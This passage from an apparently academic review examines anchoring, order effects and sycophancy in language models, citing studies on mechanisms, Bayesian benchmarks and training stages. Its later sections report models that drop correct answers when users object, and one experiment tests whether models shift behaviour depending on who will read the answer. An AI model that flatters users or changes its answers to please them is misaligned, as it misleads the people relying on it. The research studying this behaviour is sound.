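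The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, so the researchers call anchoring shallow. The model's own first answer ("Higher" or "Lower") hardly mattered, which suggests that the model wasn't merely staying consistent with what it had just said. The layer result is weaker evidence, because attention can copy a number from its place in the prompt to the end, where the network produces its answer. The original position would then stop mattering even if the number still influenced the later layers.

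Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the connections between the network's components. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer and the two anchors. In one question, the right answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and a control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number.

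The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without instruction tuning. All four models shifted towards the anchors. Assuming the options ran exactly from the low anchor to the high one, the index was about 0.34 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and below 0.1 for both Llama models.

To trace the effect, they used the margin between the network's raw score for the right option and its score for the anchor. They ranked every connection by its estimated influence on this margin. Then they ran the control prompt, kept the activity on the top-ranked connections, and overwrote all the rest with activity from the anchored prompt. The test is how much of the anchor's effect this undoes:

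share recovered = (margin with connections kept − anchored margin) / (control margin − anchored margin)

Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method recovered 92% to 97%. Selecting whole components instead of connections never recovered more than 71%. Small selections of connections can recover much less than the average. For the instruction-tuned Llama model with low anchors, the average was 92%, but the top 5% of connections alone recovered only 41%.

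The important connections were in the middle and late layers in Qwen and earlier in Llama, so "shallow" does not describe every model. Within each model, about two-thirds of the top connections were the same for high and low anchors, and connections selected using one type of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. Instruction tuning changed the top connections more than switching between high and low anchors did. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the untuned Qwen model recovered 92% of its margin, but the connections that ranked highest in the tuned version recovered only 29%.

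This is good causal evidence that the selected connections carry the difference between the two prompts, but it doesn't show that they are specific to anchoring. The control prompt contains no number in that sentence, so the same connections might carry any number that appears there, useful or not. If they also carry informative numbers, disabling them would make the model ignore real evidence too. Owusu and colleagues would need to repeat the test with an informative number to find out.

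The margin is also an imperfect measure of anchoring. Its correlation with the shift in the model's average answer ranged from 0.18, for the instruction-tuned Llama model with high anchors, to 0.75. Since the anchor is one of the options, a model might favour it just because it matches a number in the prompt, without revising any estimate.

### Confidence

An earlier 2026 paper by Owusu and Feldman examined which models are susceptible to anchors. According to a summary by Owusu and colleagues, a model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong, while a model with low confidence remains susceptible even when it is accurate. Resistance to anchors is therefore poor evidence that a model knows the answer.

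A pricing test in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* fits this pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 showed anchoring indices of 13% and 6%, while the other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. Identical answers suggest high confidence, though they could also come from a fixed calculation.

A link with confidence is what one would expect from a reasoner who takes the anchor for a clue. If the reasoner's own estimate and the clue have independent, normally distributed errors, the clue should get this weight:

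weight on the clue = own variance / (own variance + clue's variance)

Suppose the clue is typically off by 100. A reasoner whose own estimate is typically off by 50 should give the clue a weight of 2500/12,500, or 0.2, while one whose estimate is typically off by 10 should give it only 0.01. These weights are the anchoring indices the two reasoners would show. If the number is known to be random, the right weight is zero, however unsure the reasoner is. So we cannot tell from the finding about confidence whether a model is making a mistake or treating the number as evidence.

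### When the number may be a real hint

Many experiments leave this question open. In Zeng and Zhang's test with invented earlier risk estimates, the index was 0.33, but the model had no way of knowing that the figures were invented. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o high or low hints, and 151 of 162 differences between the answers were in the same direction as the hints. Telling the models to ignore the hint did not solve the problem, nor did step-by-step reasoning. The hints included factual statements and expert opinions, which a sensible reader would normally use, so failing to ignore them when told to is a clearer fault than using them in the first place.

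Similarly, a user who suggests a price may know the market, so it is reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards that price, depending on how plausible it is. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that after a single "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even when it was implausible.

An experimenter could test whether a model's estimates shift toward a number that the model itself rates as uninformative. In one chat, the model would read a description of where the number came from, then state how probable that number is if the true answer is high and if it is low. Equal probabilities give a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning the number is not evidence either way. In a separate chat, the model would see the same description and number and estimate the answer. If the ratio was 1, a consistent shift toward the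 number would be an error by the model's own likelihoods. A third version should attribute the number to a reliable source, to check that the model is unsure enough for its estimate to move at all.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran the last two parts of this design on 50 factual questions. Each anchor was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that errors of the same proportion count equally.

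With the random-number generator and reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, so its estimates moved almost as far apart as the anchors. Doubt about whether the number was really random cannot plausibly justify this. If a model assigns probability p to the number being a real hint, and a real hint would deserve a weight of w, its index should be roughly p × w. Since w is at most 1, p would have to be about 0.95 or higher to justify Qwen3-8B's index. The same doubt could reasonably justify an index of 0.05.

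Newer and larger models anchored much less. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor Claude showed statistically significant anchoring on the random numbers. Jhang did not formally test GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash because they could already answer too many of the questions in a trial run. Thirty of the 50 questions came from a dataset that Huang and colleagues had designed to be unfamiliar to models. A model that remembers the answer can give it without relying on an anchor, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts and other estimates that no model can recall.

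The choice of set-up can also determine whether a study finds anchoring. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran an anchoring test in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the distance between the anchors, how the prompt delivered them and how the analysis treated outliers. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. By choosing among these versions, a researcher could report consistent anchoring in three models from different families, or no anchoring.

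## Order effects from early and late evidence

A coin lands heads four times and then tails four times. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now put the chance of heads at (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.50, and would give the same answer if the tails had come first. But suppose each flip counts only 0.8 times as much as the one after it. The four tails then count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95 flips and the four older heads as only 1.21, so the estimate becomes:

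(1.21 + 1) / (1.21 + 2.95 + 2) = 0.36

With the tails first, the same calculation gives 0.64. The flips are the same, but the two answers are 28 points apart.

Psychologists use "recency" for extra weight on late evidence and "primacy" for extra weight on early evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn found both in people, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). A reasoner with an equally strong primacy effect would give 0.64 when the heads came first and 0.36 when the tails came first.

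Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured both effects with a single number, β:

| β | Weight at step t on evidence from step u | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0 | e^(−β(t − u)) | Recency |
| 0 | 1 | None |
| Below 0 | e^(β(u − 1)) | Primacy |

The discount in the coin example corresponds to a β of about 0.22. Guiomar and colleagues estimated β from a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the 90% button. The best players, human or model, had a β close to zero, while weaker models often had large positive or negative values. Extended reasoning moved models' β closer to zero.

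In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. The fitted memory of gpt-oss-20b favoured C to the end with little reasoning but switched to A with more. This was a single example, and β is hard to estimate for models that choose almost at random.

### The martingale test

By 2024, several papers had argued that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way. Falck and colleagues were the first to strongly challenge that view.

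They had models invent further results many times, as in the drug-trial example, and checked whether the average invented result drifted. They also checked for drift that depended on what the model had just invented. To allow for chance, they ran the same procedure on a true Bayesian model and used the spread of its scores as the acceptable range.

On coin flips, with 50 real results and 25 invented ones, most models stayed within the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 invented flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main comparison. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about a symptom and a disease.

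Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues point out this problem, which is why they relied mainly on short sequences and removed outliers. They also suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the older GPT-3.

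Any model that fails this test is sensitive to order, but some models that pass it are too. Suppose a model's new estimate is always 0.8 times its old estimate plus 0.2 times the result of the latest flip. Under the model's own predictions, the expected result of each flip equals the old estimate, so the expected change is zero and the model passes. It still gives the last flip far more weight than the first. Researchers therefore have to reorder the evidence to rule out a recency effect.

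### Bayesian on average, but not in any one order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian reasoners, but argue that the failures may cost little. They measure the cost in log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually happened. Their main result splits a model's extra loss, compared with a Bayesian who ignores order, into two parts:

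average extra loss from one ordering = extra loss of the averaged prediction + cost of using only one ordering

The averaged prediction is the mean of the model's probabilities over many orderings of the same evidence. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the order makes no difference.

In the coin example, a model can match the Bayesian answer on average across orders while being wrong in each one. If it predicts 0.36 in one order and 0.64 in the other, the average is the correct 0.50, but each prediction is off by 14 percentage points. That error adds only about 0.06 bits to the expected log loss.

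Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the results of 256 coin flips. With a single ordering, the model's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian benchmark, and averaging over orderings reduced this gap to about 0.002. (Both figures were calculated after mixing each prediction with 1% of a uniform guess to prevent extreme penalties.) So at least on simple problems, most of the model's excess loss came from the order of the evidence.

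However, a small log loss can accompany fairly large errors in probability. The paper's bound allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between two random orderings when the loss is 0.020 bits. That could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a risk is above or below 10%.

The effect was small on ordinary benchmark questions. Chlon and colleagues gave the same model 1,200 questions from the MMLU exam, each preceded by eight solved examples, and tested each question with the examples in 16 random orders. The probability of the right answer typically varied by 1.6 points between orders. Averaging the predictions across orders raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order.

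Order mattered more when the prompt contained retrieved passages. Across 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages each, averaging over orderings saved about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen but only about 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues show that the models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Chlon and colleagues agree, and add that persistent order effects always carry a penalty and that averaging over orderings is appropriate only when the order is uninformative. A user who runs a prompt once gets the result for one ordering, and so benefits from averaging only if software computes the average.

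### The order of examples in a prompt

A few-shot prompt shows a model several solved examples before the real question. The examples are usually independent, so their order should not matter. Gupta and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that it does. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that the order of examples can skew a model's answers. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that order affects performance, and they searched for better orderings.

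Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested whether models use all the examples in a prompt equally. Partway through the prompt, they changed the rule that linked each text to its label. The Llama and Falcon models they tested gave more weight to examples near the question, whereas with equal weighting the order of the two rules would not have mattered. This recency effect is hard to fault here, because when the rule has visibly changed, the latest examples are the best guide to the next answer.

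*SMMILE* (2025) found a recency effect even though the rule did not change between examples. It tested models that read both images and text on 69 medical problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. The models did better when that example came last. They may have given the last example too much weight as evidence, or may just have tended to repeat the last answer they saw.

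Other studies find an advantage for early positions. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the whole block of examples around the prompt in ten open models. Accuracy was most stable and up to 6 points higher when the examples came at the start, and smaller models were the most sensitive to position. Because the examples moved together, the results support putting the block early but don't show whether the first example outweighs the last.

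*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) directly measured how strongly Gemma 4 favours early items. It found primacy across ten versions of the test, but the size of the effect varied widely with the wording. Its measure, half the effect of position in natural-log units, was −0.17 in one version and −0.88 in another. If these are log-odds, an item that should be at 50% would reach 54% in the favourable order in the first version and 71% in the second. A single measurement is therefore a poor guide to how strong the bias will be in a different prompt.

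*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that some models favour the beginning of a prompt and others the end. It also reports that the balance shifts with the task and the length of the context, and that recency dominates in longer inputs. Averaging over models or tasks could therefore hide strong effects in opposite directions.

The effect also appears when a model has to estimate an unknown function from a few measurements. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) added the same measurements in different orders. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this problem, always ended with the same estimate and uncertainty. The language model's final state depended on the order, and its confidence sometimes fell and then recovered as measurements were added.

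### The Old Bailey in two orders

People usually present evidence as part of a story or an argument, which experiments with coins and labels lack. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) used transcripts of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each trial into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each one supported guilt. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, then read the evidence in three equal rounds and decided after each round whether to convict.

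One version began with the evidence that most favoured conviction, and the other reversed the order. For example, in an 1800 robbery trial, Ann Griffiths swore that George Gowens had knocked her down and taken a twenty-shilling note, while an officer swore that she had been too drunk to attend the first hearing. A court that has heard both testimonies should reach the same verdict whichever came first.

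The models convicted significantly more often when the strong evidence came first, and conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed it, even with instructions to update as a Bayesian would. The researchers attribute this to primacy, saying that the models discounted the weak later evidence.

Some of this pattern is correct updating. The evidence least favourable to conviction may favour the defence, in which case the conviction rate should fall. The two versions also present different evidence until the last round, so even a perfect juror would show a large gap between them after the first round. At that stage, GPT-5 under Bayesian instructions convicted in 87.0% of cases when the strong evidence came first and in 21.9% when it came last.

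A gap between the two versions is an order effect only if it appears in the final round, when the model has seen all the evidence in both. The researchers report that models violated order invariance, but also describe it as partly preserved. Their explanation, that models discount later evidence, fits a final gap better than it fits the sharp fall in convictions before the final round, because a model that discounted later evidence would have kept convicting.

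When a prosecutor follows strong evidence with weak, a juror might also reasonably infer that the prosecutor may have nothing better left. That could justify less confidence in guilt after the second round, even if the weak evidence itself points slightly towards guilt. It would not obviously justify a different final verdict.

### How the network gives positions different weights

Attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, partly explains these order effects. In each layer, the network updates its representation of a token by taking a weighted average over other tokens. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask is needed because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not see it in advance. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that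 the mask makes information flow in only one direction, so the first token can influence every later one while the last can influence only itself.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first token's advantage grows with depth. By the second layer, the representations of later tokens already contain information from the first token, so attending to them brings in more of it. In their simplified network, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers increases.

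Many models also have a positional encoding that weakens attention to distant tokens, which favours recent ones. The table shows how the two effects compete in a three-token example, giving the share of the last token's representation that comes from each token. In the middle column, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. In the right-hand column, attention halves with each step back.

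| Layers | Equal attention | Attention halves with each step back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 14%, 29%, 57% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 35%, 33% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 48%, 33%, 19% |

With the distance penalty, one layer produces recency, two layers nearly cancel it, and three produce primacy. This may help explain why different models favour different ends of the prompt. But the calculation, like the theorem, leaves out the skip connections that carry each token's own content forward in real transformers. It also treats attention as fixed, whereas a trained network can direct attention to whatever is relevant.

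Gupta and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much attention models gave to different stretches of coin flips and how accurate the resulting estimates were.

Chlon and colleagues tested the role of positional encoding by changing the position numbers inside Qwen2.5 7B while keeping the text and weights the same. When the numbering restarted with each example, the variance between orderings fell about 21-fold, although the predictions became slightly less accurate. They also trained small transformers from scratch and found no order sensitivity in the version without positional encoding. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the positional encoding, not the transformer architecture.

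That conclusion goes too far for ordinary language models. The small network's final step pooled all positions and was designed to ignore order when there was no positional encoding, so the result follows from the design. Wu and colleagues' theorem shows that a causal mask can favour early tokens even without positional encoding. The mask may also explain some of the order sensitivity that remained in Qwen after the change in numbering. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) tried three ways to make a transformer ignore order. Changing the mask worked better than shuffling the training data or adding a penalty for order sensitivity.

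Training also influences order effects. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes networks trained to recall lists of words. Recency suited the task, because some training data required the network to retrieve recent items. Primacy appeared in a recurrent network, which processes text strictly from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder attends in both directions. Since the recurrent network is not a transformer, primacy does not depend on the transformer's causal mask alone.

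### When older evidence should count for less

All the calculations so far assume that the order of the evidence carries no information. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that this may be false if the source changes over time or if someone chose each example based on the earlier ones.

Even the opening example is less clear-cut than it seems. A single coin of unknown bias has a 1 in 630 chance of producing exactly four heads followed by four tails. Two unrelated coins, one for each half, have a 1 in 25 chance. The sequence is therefore about 25 times as probable if somebody swapped the coin halfway. A reasoner who gave such a swap a prior probability of just under 3% should raise it to about 42%. If there was a swap, the chance of heads on the next flip is 1/6, and otherwise it is 1/2, so the estimate is:

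0.42 × 1/6 + 0.58 × 1/2 = 0.36

An estimate of 0.36 could come from a fixed discount on earlier flips or from a reasonable suspicion that the coin had changed, so that estimate alone can't show whether a model is biased. An experimenter could distinguish the two by presenting the same flips in a thoroughly mixed order. The suspicious reasoner would then have little reason to think the coin had changed and would move back towards 0.50, while a model with a fixed discount would still give more weight to the latest flips.

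Discounting was useful for the coin that Gupta and colleagues switched from 75% heads to 25% midway. The table gives the discount factors they estimated for three models. (Their formula also discounts the prior, which would turn the 0.36 of the opening example into 0.31.)

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
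| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

For this coin, a discount factor near 0.9 works best, with a typical error of about 15 percentage points in the estimated chance of heads, compared with about 26 points without discounting. The untuned Llama model and the tuned Mistral model were therefore close to ideal. A factor of 0.31 gives an error of about 31 points, which is worse than no discounting, because the latest flip alone gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Because the coin changed, some extra weight on recent flips is justified, but not as much as the tuned Gemma model gave them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning generally makes models more willing to switch, although Mistral went the other way.

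Ideally, a model would use the order of evidence only where it matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found this pattern in models fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from independent sets of three objects, and shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions for this experiment, but it also produced sequences that the experiment could never have generated, which may partly explain the change.

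A remedy that removes all sensitivity to order would also remove the sensitivity that some tasks require. Chlon and colleagues repeated their change of position numbers on a task where the first example had a special meaning. Restarting the numbering raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because the model could no longer reliably identify which example came first. On the coin-like task, the same change had raised the log loss only from 0.62 to 0.64.

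## Sycophantic revision under objection

A user's opinion is evidence, so a model may be right to change its answer when a user disagrees. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 75% and option B 10% on a four-option question, and the user says "I think it's B". If the user is right half the time and spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong options, the user is three times as likely to say B when B is correct as when A is. The odds of A against B fall from 7.5 to 2.5, so the model should keep its answer. If the user is right 90% of the time, the user is 27 times as likely to say B when B is correct as when A is, so the model should switch to B.

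Sycophantic revision means moving further towards a person's stated view than is justified by that view's value as evidence. Counting how often a model changes its answer can't distinguish sycophantic revision from a sound update.

### Comparing the user with somebody else

In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues ask models for the same probability in three versions of a prompt. The first gives a piece of evidence without anyone's opinion. The second adds that a named third party believes in the outcome because of that evidence, and the third replaces the name with "I". They measure sycophancy as any extra change in the probability from the second version to the third. The questions, such as how an unfinished conversation will end or whether an action is moral, have no certain answer.

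| Model | Shift in log-odds from a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra shift was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied widely. From a starting point of 50%, it was about 26 percentage points in the smallest Llama model and about 2 in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Even this shift may not be purely social, because a user who asks how a conversation will end is more likely to be taking part in it than a stranger with a random first name.

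The third-party column has a different problem. The version without opinions presents the evidence as true ("Suppose we know that"), while the other two mention it only as somebody's reason for a belief. Evidence mentioned this way is weaker, so it should produce a smaller update, which may hide some of the third party's influence.

Atwell and colleagues also measure error against the model's own Bayesian posterior, which includes the evidence but gives the user's opinion no weight. If the evidence justifies 70% confidence in a claim and a user who is right 60% of the time agrees with the claim, the correct posterior is 78%, yet the benchmark would count the extra 8 points as error. They could fix this by also asking the model how likely the user would be to hold the view if it were true and if it were false.

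### When sycophancy reduces the error

A model that under-reacts to evidence can get closer to the benchmark by deferring to the user. Suppose the model's own likelihoods imply a probability of 80%, but its estimate is 65%. If the user says "I believe it will happen" and the model raises its estimate to 75%, its error falls from 15 points to 5, although the user has added no new facts. If its estimate had started at 90%, raising it would have increased the error.

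Atwell and colleagues found that in GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by 9.7 points where the model had overshot and lowered it by 10.4 points where it had fallen short. Error had to rise in the first group, because they counted only cases where a probability that was already too high rose further. The overall change in error is more informative, and it was small, ranging from −3.2 to +5.9 points across the six models. Because increases and decreases in error can offset each other, a researcher who looked only at the average could easily miss a strong tendency to defer.

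They then tried two training methods on Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, they picked the 200 answers per task that came closest to the benchmark when the prompt contained no opinion, and trained the model to give those same numbers in all three versions. For BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of candidate posteriors, with the more Bayesian one marked as preferred. Both methods significantly reduced the error in all three versions. The effect on deference was more mixed:

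| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user | Total shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly closed the gap between the user and the third party, but partly by making the model follow the third party. When the researchers sampled five answers per question instead of taking one, BayesSFT increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. The evidence for reduced deference is therefore stronger for BayesDPO, though it comes from one very small model. Both methods also train the model to give no weight to anyone's opinion, which would be a mistake when the user is an expert.

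### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. A model trained on such preferences could learn to agree with users.

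Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each possible answer changes in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes. If every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correcting answer another, then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

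If β times the reward gap is 1, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterwards. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time will reach only 0.27%, because the training amplifies an existing tendency. On benchmark questions, a substantial minority of prompts had a reward gap in favour of agreement.

This multiplier has the same form as a likelihood ratio, so a model that has learned to please users could give the same answers as one that overrates their reliability. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary who makes the claim or who reads the answer, or find out when in training the behaviour appears.

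### What each stage of training adds

Developers usually train a model in three stages: pretraining on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and then preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on saved versions of three small open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

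This is strong evidence against preference training as the main direct cause in these models. Human approval could still be an indirect cause, because many of the example answers came from stronger models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers in the training data scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. The first is following a claim that comes with the question. Models with only pretraining already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same in the base model and its finished version in 196 of 200 cases.

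The second behaviour is giving up a stated answer when the user objects. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Most post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. "I think the answer is B" changed 12% to 52% of correct answers when it was included with the question, and 61% to 100% when the user said it after the model had answered.

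In the finished OLMo-2 model, that reply overturned all the most firmly held answers. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence shifts the log-odds equally however confident the model is, so it should overturn fewer firmly held answers than weakly held ones. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 99% and the user's 0.1%, the user's opinion would need a likelihood ratio of 990 to justify a switch. Finished models are overconfident, so the true odds are less extreme, but a user's "I think" is hardly ever evidence that strong.

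The evidence about base models in conversation is less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than fine-tuned ones in two-turn tests, though the rebuttals in those tests included justifications and citations. Base models also perform poorly in the chat format. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), four base models answered only 11% to 16% of ordinary questions correctly in that format, and for three of the four, using it reversed the comparison with the finished model.

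### Sycophancy as a form of updating

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) proposes that models have a useful general tendency to revise their answers in light of context, and that sycophancy on factual questions occurs when they give the user's claim too much weight. On this account, sycophancy has less to do with the user than researchers assume. The team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on exam questions the models had answered correctly. To each question they added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that a different model had found most plausible.

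Their first premise is that models follow false claims from many sources, and the four models did so whether the claim came from the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The tool is the clearest case, because the model calls it directly and no person has expressed a view. An acquaintance's opinion still reaches the model through the user, who may seem to share it. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma moved 2.58 times too far after opposing advice also fits the premise, since the adviser was another language model.

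Some of this effect may come from the mere mention of an option, much as in anchoring, rather than from a claim about it. As a control, Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. It moved their models at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B, and sometimes just as far. The October study had no such control, so some of its changed answers may have this cause.

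The user also had more influence than a neutral third party, as in BASIL. The approval account predicts this, but it may also be a reasonable discount for hearsay, because the third-party prompts were second-hand reports such as "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B".

The second premise is that models follow a source more often when it looks more reliable. The researchers described sources as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and adoption of the false answer rose with the figure. Many of these changes could be correct reasoning. Suppose a question has ten options, the model thinks its answer is 16 times as probable as the one the source names, and the source spreads its errors evenly. Bayes' rule then gives:

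| Source's accuracy | Likelihood ratio for the named option | Resulting odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.25 | 7.1 to 1 for the model's answer |
| 50% | 9 | 1.8 to 1 for the model's answer |
| 90% | 81 | 5.1 to 1 for the named option |

An ideal reasoner would adopt the false answer from the 90% source. In practice the odds would be closer, because when a source is wrong, it tends to give the most plausible wrong option. If half of the source's mistakes were this particular answer, the odds in favor of it would be only 1.1 to 1. This premise is good evidence that models take reliability into account, but it isn't evidence against the approval account, which makes no prediction about how models rank other sources.

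The third premise is that models favor a reliable source over the user. In one prompt, a university professor backed one wrong answer and the user backed another. When the models changed their answers, they usually sided with the professor. Pleasing the user therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. If models weigh the user's claim as evidence and add a bonus for pleasing the user, they will still favor the professor's answer whenever the difference in evidence is larger than the bonus.

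### Whether models believed the user would not see the answer

The fourth premise comes from an experiment that varied the stated audience. A system message said either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would ever see it. Both versions said that only factual correctness counted towards the score. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

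To check whether the models had ignored the message, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and whether the user could reply. They also added a side decision scored in points. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. A model that used the message should choose "RELAY" only when the user would receive the response. The researchers report that the models understood the condition and used it when it affected their score.

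These checks show that a model can apply the rule, but it may not accept the rule as true. A model could solve the points problem as a puzzle and still treat the conversation like any other.

The larger difficulty is that the approval account might predict the same result even if the models believed what they were told. Preference training rewards answers that people read and liked. It gives a model no practice with answers that nobody will read, so it could produce a general habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on the audience. The experiment is decent evidence against deliberate flattery, but it does little to test for such a habit.

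### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The fifth premise is that sycophancy and useful updating depend on some of the same weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad collected 512 sycophantic answers from each of two open models and estimated how much less likely those answers would become if each weight were zero:

predicted rise in loss = −weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

They left unchanged the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the rate of yielding to the user from 57.4% to 37.5%. Performance hardly changed on most general tests, including one where the model had to learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples. The table gives the average change in log-odds towards the answer in the claim.

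| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama's response to users' false claims fell by 35%, and its response to reliable corrections fell by 53%. For Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, so the change reduced its response to false claims more than its response to reliable corrections.

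When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched those selected for sycophancy. Two selections based on different sycophancy examples shared 85% of their weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a selection based on factual recall shared about 1% with the sycophancy selection. The weights involved in sycophancy therefore partly overlap with those involved in responding to reliable sources.

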